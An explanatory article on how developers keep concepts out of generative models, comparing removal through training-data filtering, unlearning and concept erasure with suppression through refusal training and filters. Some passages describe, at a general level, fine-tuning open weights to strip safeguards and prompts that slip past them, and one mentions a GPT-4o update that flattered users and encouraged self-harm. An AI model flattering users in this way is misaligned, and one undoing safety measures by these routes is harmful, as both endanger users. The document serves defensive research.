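# Removing a concept from a generative model or training the model to refuse it: how developers can choose

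## What separates a model that cannot from a model that will not?

A generative model produces text, images or video in response to a request, usually a written prompt. Developers often want to keep certain things out of the results, such as sexual images of children, a private person's face, a studio's cartoon character or working instructions for a chemical weapon. One method is removal, which means the model lacks the ability to produce the thing, either because the developer never taught it or because the developer altered the model afterwards. The other is suppression, which leaves the ability in the model but makes the model, or the service around it, decline to use it.

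A model that cannot produce a picture and one that will not can look identical to an ordinary user, who doesn't get the picture either way. The two behave differently when someone asks in a way the developer did not foresee, or obtains the model itself and changes it.

### How a model gets its abilities

A model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, which are billions of numbers, determine what it does with an input, and they start out random. Training is a long series of small corrections to these weights, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely.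 After training on enough text, a model that receives "twinkle twinkle" gives a high probability to "little" and then to "star".

Many text-to-image models work by diffusion. The developer takes a picture with a caption, adds random noise to the picture and trains the network to predict that noise. In the version behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, an encoder first compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, give the quantity that training then tries to make small:

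$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e_p)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the program added, $z_t$ is the compressed picture after $t$ steps of adding noise, $e_p$ is the caption turned into numbers, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise under the weights $\theta$. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

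Neither procedure gives a subject its own separate place in the model. A model has no row for Mickey Mouse that a developer could delete, as a clerk can delete a customer's row from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) begins with this point in explaining why removing things from models is hard.

Developers call this long first stage pretraining. It takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions. Finally, they build the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content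 checks.

Most of what a model knows seems to come from pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) interprets the evidence this way and adds that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. The U.S. Copyright Office cites research describing the stronger claim, that fine-tuning supplies only style and format, as an oversimplification at best.

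### Four places to act

A developer can intervene at four points in that sequence. For example, a user might ask an image model for "Mickey Mouse riding a bicycle", a request unlikely to hurt anyone, when the developer does not want the model to draw Mickey Mouse.

Developers can intervene earliest through data filtering, which means removing material about the character from the training data before pretraining starts. If the filter catches everything, the model never connects the name with the round black ears, and the request produces a generic mouse on a bicycle.

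After pretraining, the developer can alter the model's weights to remove a concept. This is called concept erasure in image models and usually unlearning in language models. If the method works, an image model that could draw Mickey Mouse before the change will draw an ordinary mouse from the same prompt.

Refusal training is also fine-tuning, but it teaches the model to turn down certain requests. A chatbot trained this way replies that it does not draw that character. An image model on its own outputs only pixels, so it cannot reply in words, and training it to refuse becomes harder to distinguish from altering its weights. Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, had outside testers look for refusals that appear in the image itself. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) lists the "defensive" responses they were to note, including ignoring the prompt, cropping the image and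 obscuring the offending part.

The last place is outside the model, where a separate program can filter requests, outputs or both. A request filter stops a prompt containing the words "Mickey Mouse", while an output filter lets the model draw the mouse and then withholds the picture. Access rules such as identity checks, terms of use, monitoring and bans also belong here. None of these measures changes what the model can do. Because a filter has to recognise Mickey in order to block him, Bogen and colleagues conclude that a developer might remove a character from the model and still be unable to remove him from the system.

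Data filtering and altering the weights are attempts to remove a concept, while refusal training and outside filters suppress it. Altering the weights is the doubtful case, because it may only stop the model from connecting a character's name to the picture, and anyone who describes the character instead could still get the picture. Bogen and colleagues count most methods that modify a finished generative model as suppression. The survey *SoK* (2025) sorts methods for language models by what their designers intended, and treats suppression as the more practical choice because full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. Sorting by intention is reasonable, but a developer can only find out whether a concept was removed or suppressed by testing the model.

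In practice developers combine the four approaches. For its FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs filtered nudity, pornography and known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of the pretraining data, then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress certain concepts. It released the models with filters and restrictive licences, and now sends takedown requests to sites that misuse them.

### What counts as a concept

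All four presuppose that somebody can say what "Mickey Mouse" covers. A concept, in the sense that matters here, is a property together with a rule that labels every output: 1 if the output has the property, 0 if it does not. Wang and colleagues write the rule as a function $O(x, c)$ of an image $x$ and a concept $c$, and call it an oracle. Once the rule is fixed, "the model cannot" gets an exact meaning. An altered model has unlearned $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ if, for every prompt $p$,

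$$\Pr\left[O(x, c) = 1\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is an image that the model generates from $p$. Whatever anyone types, the chance of getting the concept is at most $\varepsilon$, and with $\varepsilon = 0$ the model cannot produce it at all. The word "every" does most of the work. A model that draws no horse when the prompt contains "horse", but draws one when the prompt mentions a jockey at a racetrack, fails the definition.

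This standard is demanding, and nobody can check it directly because testers can only try a sample of prompts. It also applies only to fixed weights, so a model might meet it at release and stop meeting it after someone else trains the model further.

The verdict is also only as reliable as the classifier that labels the pictures. Wang and colleagues used one built on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and a different classifier could give different results. The choice hardly matters for horses and castles, since most people would label those pictures the same way.

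For other targets it matters a great deal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask what a language model should lose when told to forget Stephen King. It could be the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. An order to forget harmful behaviour is just as unclear, since it might cover only step-by-step weapons instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Even the scope of a single fact is uncertain. If the model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

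In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define the removal of a concept by reference to $S^{\text{full}}$, the complete set of training examples that show it. The aim is a model indistinguishable from one trained on everything except $S^{\text{full}}$. They concede that in practice a developer may be unable to say what belongs in that set, and that a few representative examples do not determine it. Without a labelling rule, there is no definite set to filter out and no definite test to pass, so two careful developers could each remove "Stephen King", produce quite different models, and have no way to establish which of them had succeeded.

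A developer who draws an arbitrary line around a concept may delete too little or too much. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Deleting only the copyrighted images leaves in photographs of people dressed as Spiderman for Halloween. Deleting everything connected with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form will probably remove Spiderman, but also much else. Copyright law does not settle where to draw the line, because courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" and nobody has turned that test into a formula.

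Vague targets make suppression harder too. But a developer can quickly rewrite the rule for a suppression filter, whereas changing what a training-data filter removes may require pretraining the model again.

### Why neither guarantees the other

Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression are different goals and that achieving one does not guarantee the other, so removing something from a model may not stop it from appearing in the outputs. They use "removal" narrowly, to mean eliminating the influence of particular training data, and their standard for it is deleting the data and retraining from scratch.

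Suppression, such as a filter that hides somebody's photographs, does not undo the photographs' effect on the model's weights, so it will probably not satisfy a statute that requires the developer to delete the data. Sometimes, though, the law requires only that information be hidden. In a 2019 case about search results, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to keep certain links from appearing in the relevant countries, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying information.

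Deleting information from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model cannot produce it. If developers delete a phone number and retrain the model, it may still produce that number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. A model can infer a person's state of health from data about similar people plus a few details in the prompt. High-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. A user can also paste the deleted information into the prompt and have the model reason about it as if it had never been deleted.

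Their most concrete case is CommonCanvas, an image model trained on roughly 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences. The collection held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World, and the model draws a recognisable Mickey when given his name. This is good evidence that filtering by licence does not reliably remove a concept. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim, since the model had seen Mickey, just not in Disney's own pictures. CommonCanvas does not show whether a model that had never seen him in any form could still assemble him from a description through composition, the ability to combine things learned separately.

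Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a training set of shapes. The developer deletes two circles and a star, then retrains the model. The new model still handles the deleted circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because stars were rare. Deleting examples therefore removes what the model could learn only from them, so a developer who wants to remove the concept of a circle has to find every circle.

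Later writers accept the gap but disagree about how to respond to it. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified data, judged against a retrained model. They note that a model that refuses every question on a subject can do very well on common tests of forgetting while behaving nothing like a model that never saw the data. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that developers should instead certify a model's outputs. Small differences in weights can produce large differences in output, so closeness to a retrained model does not guarantee anything about what the model will generate.

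The second position seems right for a developer who wants the concept never to appear in the model's outputs. But a certificate about outputs applies to the model as deployed, and gives little assurance about a copy that someone else has modified.

### Open and closed weights

If a developer keeps a model's weights closed, people use the model through the developer's service and never hold a copy. If the weights are open, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machine and change it.

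Closed weights keep every safeguard under the developer's control. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have rolled back in the same way. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies or centrally monitor their use. Closed weights don't provide complete protection, though. Cleverly worded prompts get past safeguards in both kinds of model, and some of the research on undoing safeguards by fine-tuning used services offered by closed developers.

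Suppose the developer of the model that should not draw Mickey Mouse publishes its weights. The outside filter is now a separate program that users can leave switched off. A licence may require them to run it, as Black Forest Labs' licences do for its most capable open models, but this only restrains users who are willing to comply. Refusal training is part of the published weights, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them to undo it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

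Altered weights are also part of any copy of the model, but the removal may not survive later fine-tuning. Filtering the training data leaves the least to recover, because anyone who wants to restore the concept has to find the missing material and train the model on it. But with enough data and fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues write, people can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make the work burdensome. Developers do not always know at release how burdensome it will be. Black Forest Labs expects its built-in safeguards to be harder to get round than those of other models, but says that its tests could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning.

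### The choice

The developer therefore has to choose between removal and suppression for each concept, and must do so before release if the weights will be open. Robustness is a reason to choose removal, and a stronger one the more freely the model will circulate. But removal can cause collateral loss, which is damage to abilities that were meant to stay. A model that cannot draw anything close to Mickey Mouse may also lose other cartoon mice. Removal also prevents legitimate use. The law permits some parodies of Mickey, and a service can make an exception for a satirist only if the model can still draw him. The choice may also depend partly on whether the law forbids holding the training material, having the ability, or producing the output.

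## What happens when a subject is left out of the training data?

To measure what data filtering does, researchers have to pretrain the same model at least twice, once with a subject in the data and once without it. This is expensive, and most open studies have used small models. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained a family of larger language models, with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), under a computing contract worth $476,000. Several large developers had already mentioned filtering their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

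The subject was biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a harmless stand-in for actual weapons knowledge, the researchers tested for knowledge of published facts on topics such as bioterrorism and dual-use virology (virus research with both beneficial and harmful applications).

### From a keyword list to a trained model

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had already collected on the subject. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from about 15,000 of the papers. They then discarded terms too common in general biology, which left 6,178. The list includes "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, but also "coronaviruses", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine".

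A program searched every training document for these terms. It kept documents with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the total, and flagged the rest. Such simple matching takes little enough computation to run on hundreds of millions of web pages.

Flagged documents could then go to a classifier, a much smaller language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples. It estimates the probability that a document is about the subject. The researchers set the cut-off at about 1%, so the filter discarded a document even if the classifier gave it only a 2% chance of being relevant.

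The "strong" filter discards every document that the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The "weak" filter does the same in the main stage but uses the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. Even with the classifier running in both stages, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

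The researchers trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total for the filtered models, they repeated some of the text that remained after filtering.

### What the filtered models did not know

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The questions cover biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. One question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

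Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version that doesn't show the model the options and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

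| Filter | WMDP-Bio without the guessable questions | WMDP-Bio with options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when they could not see the answer options. When they could, they did better than chance, and the researchers suspect that the models were still exploiting general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Scores on general tests of school and university subjects, common sense and reading hardly changed. Most of the weak filter's apparent gain came from one test in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, so the gain is poor evidence that filtering makes a model better.

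O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored low on biology because the filter had removed exam questions, leaving them with too little training on the format. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two percentage points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them remained. A more serious caveat is that even the unfiltered model had little knowledge. The team stopped training once that model passed 50% on the full public test, so the experiment shows only how filtering affects a model of modest ability.

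The researchers then tried to teach the models the subject by fine-tuning them on the original collection of papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after training. One of those safeguards, Circuit Breaking, uses fine-tuning to disrupt a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

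O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run a hundred can cheaply run thousands more. They expect a shortage of training material instead. The WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous text would probably be harder to assemble. If so, filtering protects best against knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

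Filtering a subject out of the training data protects very little against information that the user supplies. One research team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit Breaking reduced a model's use of supplied text and worked well in combination with filtering, but no combination they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The team points out that a person who can find the text can also read it without a model's help. This is reassuring about isolated facts, but less so about a stronger model that could combine and apply what it reads.

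### Filtering single words

A filter that discards whole documents also discards the harmless sentences in them, and it misses a dangerous sentence in a document that is mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability, so the researchers used medicine as a harmless proxy. They tried to make the models as bad at medicine and as good at biology as possible.

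Deciding which tokens are medical is difficult because "virus" can appear in an article on influenza or one on computer security. Rathi and Radford first labelled a sample using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that researchers can describe in words. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They accepted weaker evidence for neighbouring tokens, so that the label covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on this sample to label tokens using the context on both sides, and ran it over the whole training set.

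Researchers tried two ways of handling medical tokens in the training data. In masking, the model still reads "insert the catheter" as context for the words that follow, which keeps the sentence coherent, but training doesn't adjust the model based on how well it predicted those three words. Hiding also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them and can't pick up medical associations by reading them as context.

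Hiding had a much larger effect than discarding documents. For the largest model, Rathi and Radford report a "compute slowdown" in medicine of about 7,000 times, against about 30 times for document filtering. The measure depends on loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next token (lower is better). If $C_f$ is the computation that went into the filtered model, and $C_b$ is the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text, then

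$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

Suppose a developer uses 7,000 hours of computing time to train each filtered model. An unfiltered model would need about 233 hours to match the document-filtered model in medicine, and one hour to match the token-filtered model. The filtered models would lose much less ability in other subjects.

The ratio is so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If, for illustration, loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is computation, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a 19% higher loss and a 7,000-fold slowdown a 56% higher loss. The 7,000 figure also seems partly extrapolated. Computation in these runs grew roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest, and an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation would be smaller than any in the series.

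Other tests also showed a substantial effect. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model with masked tokens listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Performance fell slightly in biology and did not noticeably fall in less closely related subjects.

A filtered model might be harder to train to refuse questions about the missing subject, because it cannot recognise them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model, which had medical tokens hidden during training, declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining many more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. The researchers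 think the token-filtered model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Token filtering therefore makes removal easier to combine with refusal training, at least for a subject with its own vocabulary.

### What else the filter removes

Two measures describe a filter's mistakes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents removed}}{\text{all relevant documents}}$$

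A developer can raise recall by discarding more doubtful text, but this usually lowers precision. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on a test set drawn from the WMDP collections and 44% once the researchers added ordinary web documents.

Precision on the training data was probably much lower, since text about dangerous biology is far rarer there than in the test set. Another filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried, which used the classifier with a cut-off of 50%, removed 0.94% of the documents in the main stage. The strong filter, which used the keyword list alone, removed 8.42%, or about nine documents for every one that the classifier rated more likely than not to be relevant.

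Even the classifier, with its 1% cut-off, contributed to some odd removals. A random sample of the documents it helped to discard includes an article about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, another about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, and a passage on drought monitoring translated into French. The classifier was trained only on English text, which may explain why the French passage was removed.

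In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that a crude list of banned words, which others had used to clean an earlier web collection, had removed medical text and text by and about minorities. O'Brien and colleagues cite the study as evidence of cultural bias in content filters. Rathi and Radford cite it as evidence that good text is lost when filters remove documents with a few unwanted words. They found a similar problem in their own data, where about half the tokens in the documents that their classifier labelled medical had nothing to do with medicine.

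How much this matters is hard to judge from test scores. The general scores in *Deep Ignorance* barely fell, but the researchers warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) suggests that filters that discard low-quality text become less worthwhile as developers gain computing power and run short of text. Subject filters have a different purpose, but one with low precision also discards usable text, so the harm it does may grow too.

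Developers can also filter out any other subject, including ones that the public has good reason to learn about. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and that filters built on language models can remove more abstract viewpoints. Casper and colleagues observe that published descriptions of models often omit how much data the developer filtered, so outsiders would have trouble noticing such removals.

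### Changing one's mind

Rathi and Radford think that a developer who regrets filtering out a subject need not pretrain the model from scratch. In their experiments, most of the effect came from filtering early, and a filter that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective. They infer that a developer could train a filtered subject back in at reasonable cost, although doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. This assumes the developer has more data and computing power than the attacker, since both would do much the same training.

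O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way for a closed service to avoid retraining. Filtered models can still use text supplied in the prompt, so the developer could connect the model to a restricted library when a trusted researcher is asking. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead describes a method that keeps the knowledge in the model but trains it to refuse hazardous questions unless a special marker is present. Only the service can add the marker. This form of suppression makes sense only where the developer controls everything that reaches the model.

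### Confining a subject to removable weights

A developer can also let the model learn the subject but control which part of the network learns it. At each step of ordinary training, a program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction for every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that multiplies these corrections by a mask that depends on the text. Text about the restricted subject can then change only one region of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

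*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method. The weights are divided into a small reserved part, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, and the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$, and the training text is sorted into three groups. When text clearly belongs to the restricted subject, the program zeroes the updates to $\theta_{\text{retain}}$, so only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ changes. When text clearly does not belong, the program switches off $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, so $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ is trained to work without it. Text without a confident label trains both parts as usual. After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}} = 0$.

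Gradient routing's advantage over filtering comes from the third group. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, the labelled articles have already made the reserved weights good at biology, so a missed article mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. As they left more of the Spanish unlabelled, filtering quickly stopped working, while their method lost its effect more slowly. However, their method left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

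They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on other subjects, their method left the model worse at biology than discarding the biology articles did, even when the filter also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each restricted subject its own removable module. Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Filtering would have needed five training runs to produce a general model and four versions with one extra subject each. Roland and colleagues got all five from a single run,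 with results close to those of filtering. They could also switch on several modules at once, which gives sixteen combinations.

Roland and colleagues found that when half the labels were missing, the modular method limited what the model learned about the restricted subjects better than filtering did. The filtered model was as good at those subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while the modular model was as good as one 60% of the way through. These percentages can't be compared with Rathi and Radford's figure of 7,000, because Roland and colleagues measure progress within one training run, while Rathi and Radford compare models of different sizes.

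A developer who wants to publish the weights can delete the modules first. One who runs a closed service can keep them for approved users, so removing a subject is reversible, unlike filtering. The developer still has to choose the subjects before pretraining, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

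### How quickly fine-tuning brings a subject back

The evidence on how much fine-tuning filtered models can withstand before they relearn a subject is much less consistent than *Deep Ignorance* alone would suggest. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to 1.03 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model. After document filtering alone, the largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly the length of a novel.

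| Work | Parameters | Subject filtered out | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Dual-use biology | Answers to WMDP-Bio questions | Still resistant after about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on biology text | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million tokens |

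One novel's worth of papers is too little text to teach a model medicine. The model more likely learned the papers' format and vocabulary, which would lower its loss without teaching it many facts. The unfiltered model had learned mainly from educational web pages, so it may not have known the format well either. If so, the WMDP-Bio questions are the better test of knowledge, and the lowest number in the table understates the effect of filtering. But the number still shows that "resists fine-tuning" means little without a statement of what the model has to recover.

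Results also vary, though less, in comparisons with unlearning, where the developer alters a finished model. Shilov and colleagues needed about seven times as much text to undo filtering as to undo unlearning. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, the advantage over unlearning was only 1.5-fold with document filtering but 13-fold with hidden tokens. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information may not fully explain the resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

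Glarou and Jaggi strengthened filtering by using the discarded documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their program takes one step on the removed medical text that adjusts the weights to make the actual next token less likely. At 1.03 billion parameters, this raised the fine-tuning needed from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. The loss on general text hardly changed, but the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than after filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related idea, adding false statements about biology to the training data, and found no convincing benefit.

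### Larger models

So far, filtering seems to work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on others. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn the specifics of a subject, which the filter removes. However, they trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, and they have not tested the trend at the size of the most capable commercial models.

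It may not continue indefinitely. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need more extensive filtering, but Casper and colleagues say this is unclear. These results all concern bodies of knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems less effective against narrower behaviours. The results also may not carry over to models that work with biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the effect of scale in those models as an open question.

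Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from a handful of search results. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length to reach an answer. A separate program monitoring that reasoning would have more chances to catch it.

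## Can a concept be taken out of a finished model?

A developer has to choose what to filter before pretraining, and may learn only after release what it should have removed. Retraining from scratch takes a lot of computation. The developers of Stable Diffusion filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, and training took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip). Even then, the retraining only partly solved the problem. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the same 4,703 prompts, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the images from version 1.4 and 417 of those from version 2.0.

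Concept erasure alters the finished model instead, usually in minutes.

### Training a model away from a concept

A diffusion model can predict noise with a prompt or with an empty one. The difference between the two predictions shows which way the prompt pulls the picture. Image programs normally exaggerate this difference so that the picture fits the prompt more closely. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues reversed it, and called their method Erased Stable Diffusion. It fine-tunes the model towards this target:

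$$\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, e_c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, e_\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, e_c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, e_\varnothing)\right]$$

The left side is the prediction that the new weights $\theta$ should learn to make when the prompt names the concept $c$, such as "Van Gogh". Everything on the right comes from a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$. The term $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, e_\varnothing)$ is its prediction for an empty prompt, which leads to a picture with no particular subject. The bracket is what the words "Van Gogh" add to that prediction, and $\eta$ sets how much of it to subtract. The words would have no effect if $\eta$ were 0, and at $\eta = 1$ they push the picture away from Van Gogh as strongly as they used to pull it towards him.

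The method needs no paintings, because the model generates its own training images. The program partly generates a picture from the concept's name and runs the frozen copy on it twice, once with the name and once without. It then combines the two predictions into the target and adjusts the new weights slightly. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each concept.

The result depends on which weights the erasure changes. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the picture through the cross-attention layers. Changing only those layers ties the erasure to the name, so putting "Van Gogh" in a prompt no longer produces his style, and other artists' styles hardly change. Changing the other layers affects pictures whatever the prompt says. This suits removing nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it, but erasing Van Gogh this way also removed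 parts of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

Other methods train the model to produce a chosen replacement for the concept. *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2023) describes one that takes about five minutes per concept and can make a model draw an ordinary cat when prompted for Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity. *Obliviate* (2026) applies the subtraction to autoregressive image models, which produce a picture token by token, as a language model produces text. Raising $\eta$ generally erased more but made the pictures worse, and one of the three models deteriorated sharply.

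### Calculating new weights directly

Fine-tuning finds new weights by many small corrections. For cross-attention layers, a formula can give them in one step. Each such layer turns the numbers that represent a word, $c$, into a "key", which determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and a "value", which determines what it contributes there. Both are plain multiplications by a matrix of weights. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace the old matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

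$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

$E$ is the list of concepts to erase, and $c_i^*$ is the replacement for each one. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, the developer pairs the artist's name with the word "art", so that the name produces what "art" used to produce. For nudity, the replacement is an empty prompt. The second sum covers a list $P$ of concepts to keep and penalises any change in what their names produce.

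This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to a set of points, so it has an exact solution:

$$W = W^{\text{old}}\,(R + K)\,(A + K)^{-1}$$

$A$ is the sum of $c_i c_i^T$ over the concepts to erase (each term is a matrix, made by multiplying a column of numbers by the same numbers in a row). $K$ is the same sum over the concepts to keep, and $R$ is the sum of $c_i^* c_i^T$, which pairs each erased concept with its replacement. If every concept were its own replacement, $R$ would equal $A$ and the weights would not change. The inverse does not always exist, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes an extra term that guarantees it. The calculation takes less than a minute and can handle many concepts at once. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists and measured picture quality by FID, which compares generated pictures statistically with real ones (lower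 is better). The score rose from 14.5 for the original model to 15.1 with 100 artists erased and 72.4 with 500 erased, by which point the model was badly damaged. Some later methods can make more edits at once, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports more than 1,000 for one of them.

Most of this work used older, smaller models. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning costs too much for the newest models and that repeated closed-form edits (calculated by formula) degrade their pictures. They worked with Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Infinity, which all have a narrow layer between the part that processes the prompt and the part that makes the picture. They replaced that layer with a small network that represents concepts more separately, then switched off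 the unwanted ones. Every prompt has to pass through this network, so it is harder to detach than an added filter, but that does not show whether the erasure would survive fine-tuning.

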